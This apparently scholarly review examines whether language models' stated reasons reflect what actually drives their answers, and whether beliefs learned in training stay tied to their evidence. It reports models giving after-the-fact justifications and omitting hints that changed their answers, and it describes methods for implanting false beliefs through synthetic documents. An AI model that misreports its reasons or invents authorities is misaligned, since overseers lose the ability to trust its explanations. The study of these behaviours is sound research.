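This case is unusually easy to interpret because the explanation describes a correct method, the model got the right answer, and it had no apparent reason to conceal how it adds. Pretraining doesn't require a model's explanation of addition to match the method it uses. People have written many explanations of carrying, so a model that learns to predict text learns to produce them. Text also contains sums, but predicting a sum rewards any internal method that produces the right digits, including one nobody has described. The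 model learned how people explain addition, which is reading (A), and repeated that explanation when asked about its own method.

The explanation is partly right, since 6 and 9 determine the last digit. The tracing method captures only part of what a model computes, and the researchers chose to present cases where it worked well.

The researchers found a similar detachment in reasoning that came before an answer. One problem required the model to multiply cos(23423) by 5, but the model had no way to calculate the cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, and tracing showed that it got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach it. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and kept its result whatever the user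 suggested. Relying on the user's answer can be reasonable, since it is testimony, but the model was wrong to present it as a calculation.

### Hints that a model uses without mentioning

Researchers can look for such omissions on a larger scale by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 reasoning models with publicly available parameters 498 multiple-choice questions and added six kinds of hint, including one that played on the model's tendency to agree with the user. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that played on the tendency to agree, the overall rate was 53.9%.

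These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. He also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

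A more basic problem is that Young measured acknowledgement only in cases where the hint had changed the answer. A model that always attributed its answer to the hint would score 100%, even if it had no information about what caused its answers. Detecting this also requires cases where the hint made no difference. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) included both kinds of case in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They asked two Qwen models to explain their answers, before and after training the models on explanations of their own behaviour. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 explain the same answers as an outside observer. The table shows how often the explanations from each source attributed the answer to the hint.

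| Who explained the answer | User's opinion: hint mattered | User's opinion: hint didn't matter | Exam question: hint mattered | Exam question: hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
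| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

Training only taught Qwen3-8B to say, most of the time, that the hint had influenced its answer, whether or not it had. By Young's measure, this was a large gain in honesty about the user's influence. The larger model learned to distinguish answers the hint had influenced from those it hadn't, but not very reliably.

### What happens when researchers edit the prompt

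Planted hints are artificial, and the researcher knows the suspected cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues therefore built a system called CHIVE to investigate odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second model picks out something unexpected in the responses. The second model then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how much each edit changes the rate of the behaviour. It also writes an explanation, but the researchers rely only on the measured rates because the explanation may be partly wrong.

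In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the first input, then adds the second. With inputs 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example giving it as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma got the range wrong in only 1 of 30.

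According to the investigating model's report, Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly, then contradicted it in its summary and gave the answer suggested by the misleading names. Replacing only "max" raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 83%, and replacing only "min" raised it to 93%. The error mostly needed both names, so removing either one revealed its influence. Removing one of the doctor's two reasons did not reveal its influence, because the other was sufficient on its own.

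In another case, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses and gave the show's popularity as the reason in its chain of thought. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as if it had picked two shows at random.

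The chain of thought can also omit something the model learned in training. A user asked the same model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model wrote about a Wilson who sought peace, as the real Wilson did. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning contained nothing about how it would portray him, and in the other three it treated his neutrality as a fact. After CHIVE replaced the name with a fictional one, the model described the character as seeking peace in 3 of 30 responses.

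These cases show that stated reasons can miss the main cause in ordinary use, but they don't show how often this happens. CHIVE searches for unexpected behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues selected the examples by hand. They also filtered their main data set to keep only behaviours with a clear cause that a single edit could isolate.

They then tested whether a model can report its own reasons more accurately than an outsider can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict which edits would change their own behaviour, and used the same kind of data to train each to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, had found that people's reports of what they valued in a home were much better than observers' inferences. The result for models suggests that a model can learn to explain itself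 the way an observer would, but the comparison is loose, because the two models are small and earlier tests with planted hints gave mixed results.

Access to a model's internal activity did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that translate this activity into words or concepts, and it predicted the effects of edits no better than from the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's outputs stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. Basing an answer on a reason is a causal link of this kind, so a tool can show that a model represents a reason without showing that its answer depends on it. Karvonen and colleagues apply this to safety reports in a summary for Anthropic's research blog. They argue that a statement that a model regarded a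 forbidden shortcut as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut without that belief, and they recommend testing this directly where possible.

### Comparing the stated reason with the pattern of choices

Removing one reason at a time says little about how a model weighs several. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied this with choices between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Each attribute was low, medium or high, and neither option was better on everything. The model chose one and named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning, and fitted a formula to the choices:

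logit Pr(A) = β₀ + Σ βf · df.

Here df is how many levels option A is above option B on attribute f, and βf is how much weight the model gives that attribute. The product βf · df is the attribute's contribution. Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.6 for durability, and β₀ is zero. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on durability. The contributions are 1.0, −0.8 and 1.2, which add up to 1.4, so the model should choose A about 80% of the time. Durability contributes most to this choice, even though efficacy has a larger weight.

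The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the models named the attribute with the largest contribution in only 61.0% of cases. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as how symmetrical the packaging was, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not choosing which attribute to name at random.

The 61% match rate is partly due to the formula's mistakes. Freedman and Toni identified the main attribute from the choice that the formula predicted, so if a model chose the other option and named an attribute that favoured that option, this counted as a mismatch even if the report was accurate. If models only ever name attributes that favour their choice, the match rate is about 76% (61.0 / 80.4) in the cases where the formula predicted correctly. But guessing would also produce many matches in those cases. If the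 options were drawn at random and a model always chose the one with more advantages, naming one of those advantages at random would match about 59% of the time. The models' reports therefore seem to contain some information about their priorities, though less than the raw percentage suggests.

Some disagreements also hardly matter, because two attributes contributed almost equally to the model's choice. The named attribute differed from the largest contributor in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the top two contributions were closest, and still differed in 11.0% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

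The best evidence comes from 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred to have contributed most to its choice. When Freedman and Toni deleted the attribute inferred to have contributed most, the model changed its choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% when they deleted the one it named. The named attribute may therefore have mattered too, but less. Some of the changes were probably random, since different versions of the same problem already produced different choices about 27% of the time across the study.

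Extended reasoning brought the named attribute closer to the inferred one for both GPT-5 models and for Qwen3-14B in all three subjects tested. For Ministral, the two were further apart with reasoning, but its reasoning and non-reasoning versions were separately trained models. These results give some support to the idea that reasons written before an answer are more likely to be its real causes.

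### Problems too hard to solve without writing

Most of these tests use questions that a model could answer without written steps. Defenders of chain of thought reply that harder problems require these steps, so the answer has to depend on them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this by checking at successive points in the reasoning whether the final answer was already fixed. They trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's internal activity, interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and had another model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

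On general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the interruptions could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from near the start, long before the text reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe's accuracy rose than the text reader's. A value near zero means the written steps and the model's internal answer progressed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The two values were closer for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

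This fits the account of the Fermat answer. When a model can recall an answer, the reasoning it writes beforehand may largely justify an answer it has already settled on. But an early answer doesn't prove that the later steps have no effect. A person who suspects the answer may still check it, and would change their mind if the check failed. Boppana and colleagues found that models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe had recorded a large shift in the expected answer. Those passages therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty, although they did not consistently coincide with the shift.

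An answer can also depend on written steps without depending on what they mean to a reader. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a reasoning model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. Everything they carry forward has to be on the board, but they can leave out calculations or write in a private code. For example, a program that builds the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 could store every number with 10 added and subtract it again before use. Its answer would depend on the stored numbers, but a reader who assumed they were the sequence itself would be wrong.

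Levy and colleagues show that models can do this, but not that they usually do. They also claim that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation of a model's computation. That is too strong as a general claim, because researchers who traced a model's computation on the square-root problem found that it did what it wrote.

Readers struggle to tell which steps in a model's reasoning affect later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems and recorded which removals changed a later sentence. They then asked 80 people which of four sentences had influenced the later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

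One of their questions shows how the removal test can count a good reason as wrong. The problem concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One candidate sentence stated the distance, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the original problem also stated it. The choice scored as correct was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model wrote something else next. A reader who chose the sentence with the distance would be marked wrong, even though it was a good reason for the later statement and perhaps one of two sufficient reasons.

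Even when a model's reasoning produces its answer, that reasoning starts from premises. A model might write that patients stopped relapsing once antibiotics had cleared the bacteria, and conclude that bacteria cause ulcers. If deleting the premise changed the conclusion, the conclusion would depend on the premise within that conversation. But the model recalled the premise from training, much as it recalled that Fermat's theorem is true, and editing the prompt cannot show whether it would still recall the premise if the treatment studies turned out to be fraudulent.

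## Whether beliefs acquired in training stay connected to their evidence

A model may learn in training that antibiotics cured patients' ulcers and that bacteria cause ulcers. It could store these as separate statements because it read each one many times. Or the two could be linked, so that further training on reports that the treatment studies were fraudulent would also make the model less confident that bacteria cause ulcers. The model would cite the studies in either case, so researchers can't find out by asking it. They have to change one belief through training and see which others change.

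### Conclusions from facts met only in training

Out-of-context reasoning is a model's ability to draw conclusions from facts it saw in training that are not in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which speaks German. When a prompt then asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German.

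In one task, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) later reused the task in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. Several distances together identify the city, though any one of them fits many places. The fine-tuned models could name the city and answer further questions about it, although the training data never named it. They learned its identity from the distances, so models can learn at least some things from evidence and not only from other people's statements of what it shows.

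Models may also infer a belief from how someone with that belief reacts. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports this effect for beliefs such as "I am worthless" or "I am lovable".

The best-known failure, mentioned earlier, is the failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A", which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. If models had the same problem with evidence, a model might name the treatment studies when asked what shows that bacteria cause ulcers, but fail to mention bacteria when asked what those studies showed.

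These results come from models that are now old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that accuracy at out-of-context deduction rises steadily with each doubling of the number of parameters. But models still struggle to combine several propositions, particularly when one inference depends on the result of another. The case for bacteria has this structure, because a model would have to combine the facts that antibiotics remove the bacteria, that ulcers then stay away, and that ulcers return when the bacteria do.

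### A simple mechanism for some of these conclusions

Wang and colleagues studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model that can identify City 12345. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B using an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to one layer. They compared the vectors (lists of numbers) that the adapter added to the model's internal activity on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The two vectors pointed in almost the same direction.

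Next they replaced the adapter with a single trained vector, which they added to the model's activity. In the city task, they added it only where the code name appeared. The vector worked at least as well as the adapter on this task and two others. In one of the others, they trained the model always to choose the safe option, and the words closest to the adapter's vector included "cautious" and "reductions".

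Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of, say, Tokyo that it used to answer many kinds of questions, and that fine-tuning only had to find a vector that pushed "City 12345" towards it. They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and one of their results complicates it. The vectors that training found were very different from the obvious one, which is the difference between the model's activity for the real name and for the code name. Repeated training runs also often produced vectors that were very different from each other. In another experiment, they tried to train a model to take risks only after a trigger and then report that it had a trigger. Both the adapter and the vector failed, so the experiment can't show whether a vector would be enough for such cases.

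If the account is right, the evidence determined the vector but may not have been recorded separately. A model that treats City 12345 as Tokyo can work out the city's distance from Paris, so a distance that was once evidence for the belief now follows from it. If further training then taught the model that someone had misreported that distance, the vector might not indicate how much the belief had depended on it. People also forget evidence and keep the conclusion, but someone who remembers which survey a belief came from can reconsider it if the survey turns out to be wrong.

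### Changing one fact and checking the others

In knowledge editing, researchers change a model's answer to one question, usually by adjusting its parameters, and check whether related answers change too. After an edit that moves Seattle's Space Needle to London, the model should also say that the tower is in England. In 2023 Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for such changes, and found that edited models often failed to make them.

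It can be hard to say what else a model should believe after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, consider an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. The edit doesn't specify whether both are now American, Canadian or something else. They also note that an edit comes without a source or evidence. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so. The editing procedure only makes "London" more probable, so it can change a model's answer without giving the model a reason for the change.

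Hase and colleagues also doubt that models ever learn to revise what is stored in their parameters. The pretraining text is fixed, and predicting it doesn't require a model to take in new information about the world over time. The text includes many examples of people changing their minds, but predicting how a writer will respond to a refutation is a different skill from changing one's own parameters in response.

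To get a definite standard, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In this world some facts are evidence for others. For example, where someone studied affects what job they are likely to have. If s means that a woman studied at a certain school of architecture and a means that she is an architect, then

p(a) = p(s) · p(a|s) + (1 − p(s)) · p(a|not s).

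Suppose 70% of a school's graduates become architects, compared with 5% of everyone else (these numbers are invented). If a model assigns probability 1 to a woman having studied there, it should give a probability of 0.70 that she is an architect. If the model is then edited to assign probability 1 to her having studied elsewhere, that figure should fall to 0.05. A model that still gave 0.70 would have stored her job separately from the evidence for it.

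Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on an artificial corpus, edited the model, and compared its probabilities with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner that had the same data. The two consistently diverged. This is good evidence that the editing methods they used do not account for the links between beliefs and their evidence, but it is weaker evidence about large models, which are trained on far more varied text.

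Training a model on many repetitions of a new claim doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

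They then had each model play a game with eight city cards, one showing the true capital and one the false one. The model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted its answers. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of the direct comparisons, but its answers led to the false card in only 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% after equivalent training on true statements.

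The game exaggerates this contrast. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false card normally wins only if at least three of those answers favour it. A model that leaned towards Berlin on half the questions would rarely pick Berlin. When Tian and Rizoiu examined these questions one at a time, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, favoured the false capital's side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training. The false fact affected its answers, but much less than its 100% score on the direct comparisons suggests.

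### Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

A model that repeats a claim it was trained to make may not believe it. As Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?*, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it or might learn the response as a reflex.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) proposed three measures of how deeply a model believes an implanted claim. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For synthetic document training, they wrote a long description of a world in which the claim was true, including supporting reasoning and likely consequences. A model then turned each description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, which they mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit,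 an editing technique that changes specific associations in the model's parameters.

One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The three measures apply to it as follows:

- **Use in remote inferences:** The model writes code for a smart oven, describes safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers check whether its answers fit 450°F.
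- **Resistance to challenge:** They tell the model that someone has just fine-tuned it on something false, ask it to find the error in a text containing the claim, or have another model argue against it for four turns.
- **Similarity to genuine knowledge:** They use probes to test whether the model's internal activity represents the claim in the same way as statements it learned to be true.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false claims in inferences about distantly related matters but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents used the claims and defended them, sometimes trying to persuade the model arguing against them. Asking a trained Qwen3-32B to think longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken its implanted beliefs. In one chain of thought, it noted that the common advice was 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

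The exceptions were claims that contradict basic world knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems, and the claim even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text containing the claim, it could identify the claim as false, so it did not consistently treat either law as true.

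The strictest internal test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in it and added 20 true claims without implanting them. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these claims at a time and tested it on the remaining one. The probe classified most of the false claims as false. It missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. They acknowledge that this classification doesn't prove the model disbelieved a claim. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have detected those words.

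When Slocum and colleagues used more kinds of document but kept the total at 40,000, the model's answers to direct questions barely changed, but it used the claim much more often in contexts only distantly related to it. This suggests that a model connects a fact to its consequences when the training text uses the fact in many settings. Some of the connections may have come straight from the documents, since the descriptions they were based on included likely consequences of the claim.

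Implanting a fact in a model can also affect abilities that have no logical connection to it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that Qwen3-8B models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

### Why a deep belief may have no reason behind it

Slocum and colleagues measure the effects of a belief once a model has it, whereas basing concerns what the belief depends on. The antibiotic seller could do well on all the behavioural tests even if only his profits sustain his belief. He can sincerely use it to order stock and estimate demand, and defend it against anyone who doubts it.

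Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model's belief in a claim depends on who makes it. They rewrote the documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from believable fictional ones, or from no named source. The source made no clear difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Consistency with the invented world and direct repetition of the claim mattered much more than apparent authority.

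Ignoring authority may look irrational, but it need not be when there are thousands of documents. Suppose that each document is only 1% more likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. If the documents are independent, a thousand of them multiply the odds in its favour by

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000.

When so many documents agree, a reader hardly needs to know whether any one author is a professor. But the synthetic documents all came from the same description. A reader who realised this would count them as roughly one source, and would then care a great deal about who wrote the description. The documents also never contradicted one another, so training never required the model to treat some as more reliable than others.

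Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found signs that models can learn to rely on more reliable sources. As Hase and colleagues describe the result, models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from the kind of data that helps them predict later data than from noisy data. For example, a model might learn that texts in the style of medical guidelines predict later text better than texts in the style of brochures, and then learn more from the next guideline. Slocum and colleagues cite this work and did not see a strong effect of the same kind. Both results could be right, because Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the documents looked, not how useful similar documents had been for prediction.

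Even if a model learned more from reliable sources than from less reliable ones, its beliefs would not stay linked to those sources. A source's reliability would affect the model only during training on that source's documents. If a guideline's authors lost their reputation a year later, the model would also need some record of which beliefs had come from them in order to revise those beliefs.

Sutradhar and Roger's experiment shows how a model can give reasons for a belief that it acquired without any. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a short statement of the fact inside a tag. Afterwards they put a new false fact in the tag and asked questions about it. On simple questions, the model treated the fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged,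 the model gave up these beliefs more often than beliefs produced by training on a single fact.

The model also invented authorities that supported the new fact and dismissed the truth as outdated. It had never seen any documents about this fact, so the authorities can't have been the source of its belief. A sentence in the prompt caused the belief, and the model justified it afterward.

The scoring favoured this kind of justification. Sutradhar and Roger wanted the model to treat the fact like knowledge it had always had, so they counted an answer as a failure if it mentioned the tag or the prompt as the source. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning where it came from, even in its chain of thought. This suits their purpose of building models that can be tested under false assumptions. But a model that accurately reported why it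 gave its answer would have scored zero, so their measure of belief cannot also measure whether the model can identify its reasons.

### Withdrawing a claim or its evidence

Researchers could test whether a learned belief rests on a piece of evidence by training a model on documents that report a claim and a trial supporting it, then making two copies of the model. They would train one copy on reports that the trial was fabricated and the other on reports that an unrelated trial was fabricated. None of these reports would mention the claim. If the first copy lost more confidence in the claim, the model's belief depended on the trial. Repeating the test with a second, sound trial that also supports the claim would show whether the model loses less confidence when good evidence remains.

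Language models still repeat some claims that have been retracted. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model confidently repeats a scientific claim without accounting for later corrections. But one example can't show that a model learned of a retraction and kept the belief anyway, because its training data may have included the original paper many times and never the retraction.

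Tian and Rizoiu controlled what their models read, but they corrected the false claims directly rather than withdrawing the evidence for them. They first trained models on data in which false capitals replaced the true ones, then trained the same models on true statements. The models seemed to have recovered, preferring the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. In the card game, however, they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals but received the same correction picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

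The corrected models seem to have lost the ability to use what they had learned about these capitals, rather than to have kept the false belief underneath. They picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, and they did badly even on questions whose answer was the same for the true and the false capital. When Tian and Rizoiu had instead added false statements alongside the true ones, accuracy in the game was 82.7% after correction. The near-total failure came from one model in three runs, so it may not be typical.

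Their other experiment comes closer to separating a claim from its support. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on passages that gave either the larger or the smaller number and described either "arrests for arson" or charges over deliberately lit fires.

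| Wording of the passages | Number in the passages | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 66.7% |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 58.3% |
| Charges | 183 | 0% |
| Charges | 24 | 0% |

To a human reader, 183 arrests would be much better evidence than 24 that arsonists started the fires. The model asserted the arrests almost as often with the smaller number, so it had apparently learned the story from the wording and learned the number separately. In a related test with the original posts, only seven of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests gave the figure 183. Others kept the story but gave numbers such as 13 or 18. This is not a full test of whether a conclusion depends on its evidence, because each percentage in the table comes from only 12 answers, and claiming that people were arrested is different from claiming that arson caused the fires.

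Even if a model stopped making a claim after training that discredited its evidence, this would not establish that the belief had gone. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned one fact after another until it could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. The researchers measured how much of the original learning remained as

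(log p now − log p before learning) / (log p just after learning − log p before learning),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a standard statement of the fact. If learning raised log p from −40 to −10 and it later fell to −19, the model would have kept 70% of the gain. For facts that the model had learned from repeated statements and could no longer use, the average was about 69%. When it failed on such a fact, it usually gave the newest fact it had learned instead. A model that had just read about a fabricated trial might likewise stop mentioning bacteria because the fraud was the last thing it had learned about. The second copy in the proposed test would help to detect this, because it would also have just read about a fraud, but one with no bearing on the claim.

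## Adding the missing reasoning to training data

Developers can try to restore the reasoning that writers leave out, usually by having a language model write the missing steps and then training a model on the expanded text. They can instead reward a model for reaching correct answers, without trying to reconstruct how any person reasoned. Both methods have made models better at mathematics and science, but they do much less to explain why a particular person believes something.

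### Explaining one word at a time

Quiet-STaR, a 2024 project by Zelikman and colleagues, worked at the level of single words. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write short rationales while it processed ordinary text. According to *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), the rationales improved both the model's predictions and its reasoning on new tasks.

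In *ToW* ("thoughts of words"), Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the explanations instead. They picked 15 words at random from each of 6,000 documents, showed GPT-4o only the text before each word, and asked it to reason about what should come next. In one example, a lunch starts at noon and lasts two hours, and in the next sentence there is no flight after 2 pm. The thought inserted before "2" adds two hours to noon, a step the writer had left to the reader. A smaller model compared each guess with the real word, and when the word couldn't have been predicted, the inserted thought was just "unpredictable".

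Xu and colleagues trained five models on the documents with about 73,000 thoughts added. The models averaged 2.7 to 9.0 percentage points higher on four reasoning tests than when trained on the same documents without the thoughts. The researchers also checked 200 thoughts by hand and disagreed with about a quarter of those the smaller model had accepted as fitting the real word.

GPT-4o had to reason before it saw the word, so its thoughts did not start out as after-the-fact justifications. But a correct guess doesn't show that the writer arrived at the word in the same way.

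### Reconstructing the thinking behind a passage

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from words to passages. They regard web text as the compressed result of a longer process of thought. People who read a research paper often work out the steps that its authors skipped, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why people learn from much less text than models do. The researchers therefore had a model work out the missing steps before training.

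They split documents into chunks of about eight sentences and had GPT-4o-mini write a thought for each chunk, based on the chunk itself and the text before it. Their instructions asked for missing background knowledge and for the reasoning behind each claim. The following passage is invented. Before the procedure, it reads:

> Ulcers healed in both groups. A year later, they had returned in most patients who took only acid-reducing drugs, but in few of those who also took antibiotics. Doctors should test ulcer patients for *H. pylori* and treat the infection.

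After it, the passage might read:

> Ulcers healed in both groups. A year later, they had returned in most patients who took only acid-reducing drugs, but in few who also took antibiotics.
>
> *[Thought: Acid-reducing drugs let an ulcer heal but leave the bacteria alive. If the bacteria played no part, the two groups should have relapsed about equally often. Killing the bacteria seems to prevent relapse, so doctors need to know which patients carry them.]*
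>
> Doctors should test ulcer patients for *H. pylori* and treat the infection.

Ruan and colleagues trained their model on this material in two arrangements, chosen at random. The model learned to think before writing when the thought came before the chunk, and to infer the thought from the text when the thought came after.

Ruan and colleagues continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. The training budget was 8 billion tokens in total, including repeats and machine-written material. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on competition mathematics (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K), and multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM).

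| Training material | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion tokens of text without repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Paraphrases | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| The original text with thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

The comparison with the second kind of paraphrase is the most informative. GPT-4o-mini wrote those reasoning steps too, so learning from a more capable model's reasoning can't explain the whole gain. Pairing each thought with its own passage also helped. When Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with unrelated chunks of text, the MATH score fell to 22.4%.

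### Rounds of self-improvement

A model that learns from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts depends on how good those thoughts are, so Ruan and colleagues also had TinyLlama improve its own. They first trained it on a smaller set of texts with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. It then proposed four thoughts for each chunk of new text, and the procedure picked one at random in proportion to a weight:

w = p(Z) · p(X|Z) / q(Z|X)

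X is the chunk and Z is the thought. The first factor, p(Z), is the probability that the model writes the thought given only the earlier text, and p(X|Z) is the probability of the chunk once the thought has been added. Dividing by q(Z|X), the probability that the model proposes the thought after seeing the chunk, keeps a thought from being chosen just because the model proposes it often.

The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the chosen thoughts, and this copy proposed the thoughts for the next round. MATH scores rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers fine-tuned each model on similar problems before testing it. Choosing among more proposals, up to the eight they tried, also raised scores. Without this fine-tuning, GSM8K scores fell over successive rounds but stayed above those of models trained on the raw text. Ruan and colleagues suspect that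 training on so much mathematical text made the model worse at understanding ordinary language.

### How much of the gain comes from the thoughts

Mathematical text is a favourable case because its missing steps often follow from what is already on the page. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tried the method on general web text. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of real text, to which Llama 3.1 8B had added rationales connecting each part of a document to the next. With 32 rationales per document, the model predicted new web text as well as they estimate it would have if trained without rationales on 1.80 times as much real text.

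Ordinary paraphrases were worth 1.48 times as much text by the same measure. When Kim and colleagues joined all the paraphrases of a document into one long document, the figure rose to 1.64 without adding any reconstructed reasoning. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from having more text about the same subject in one place.

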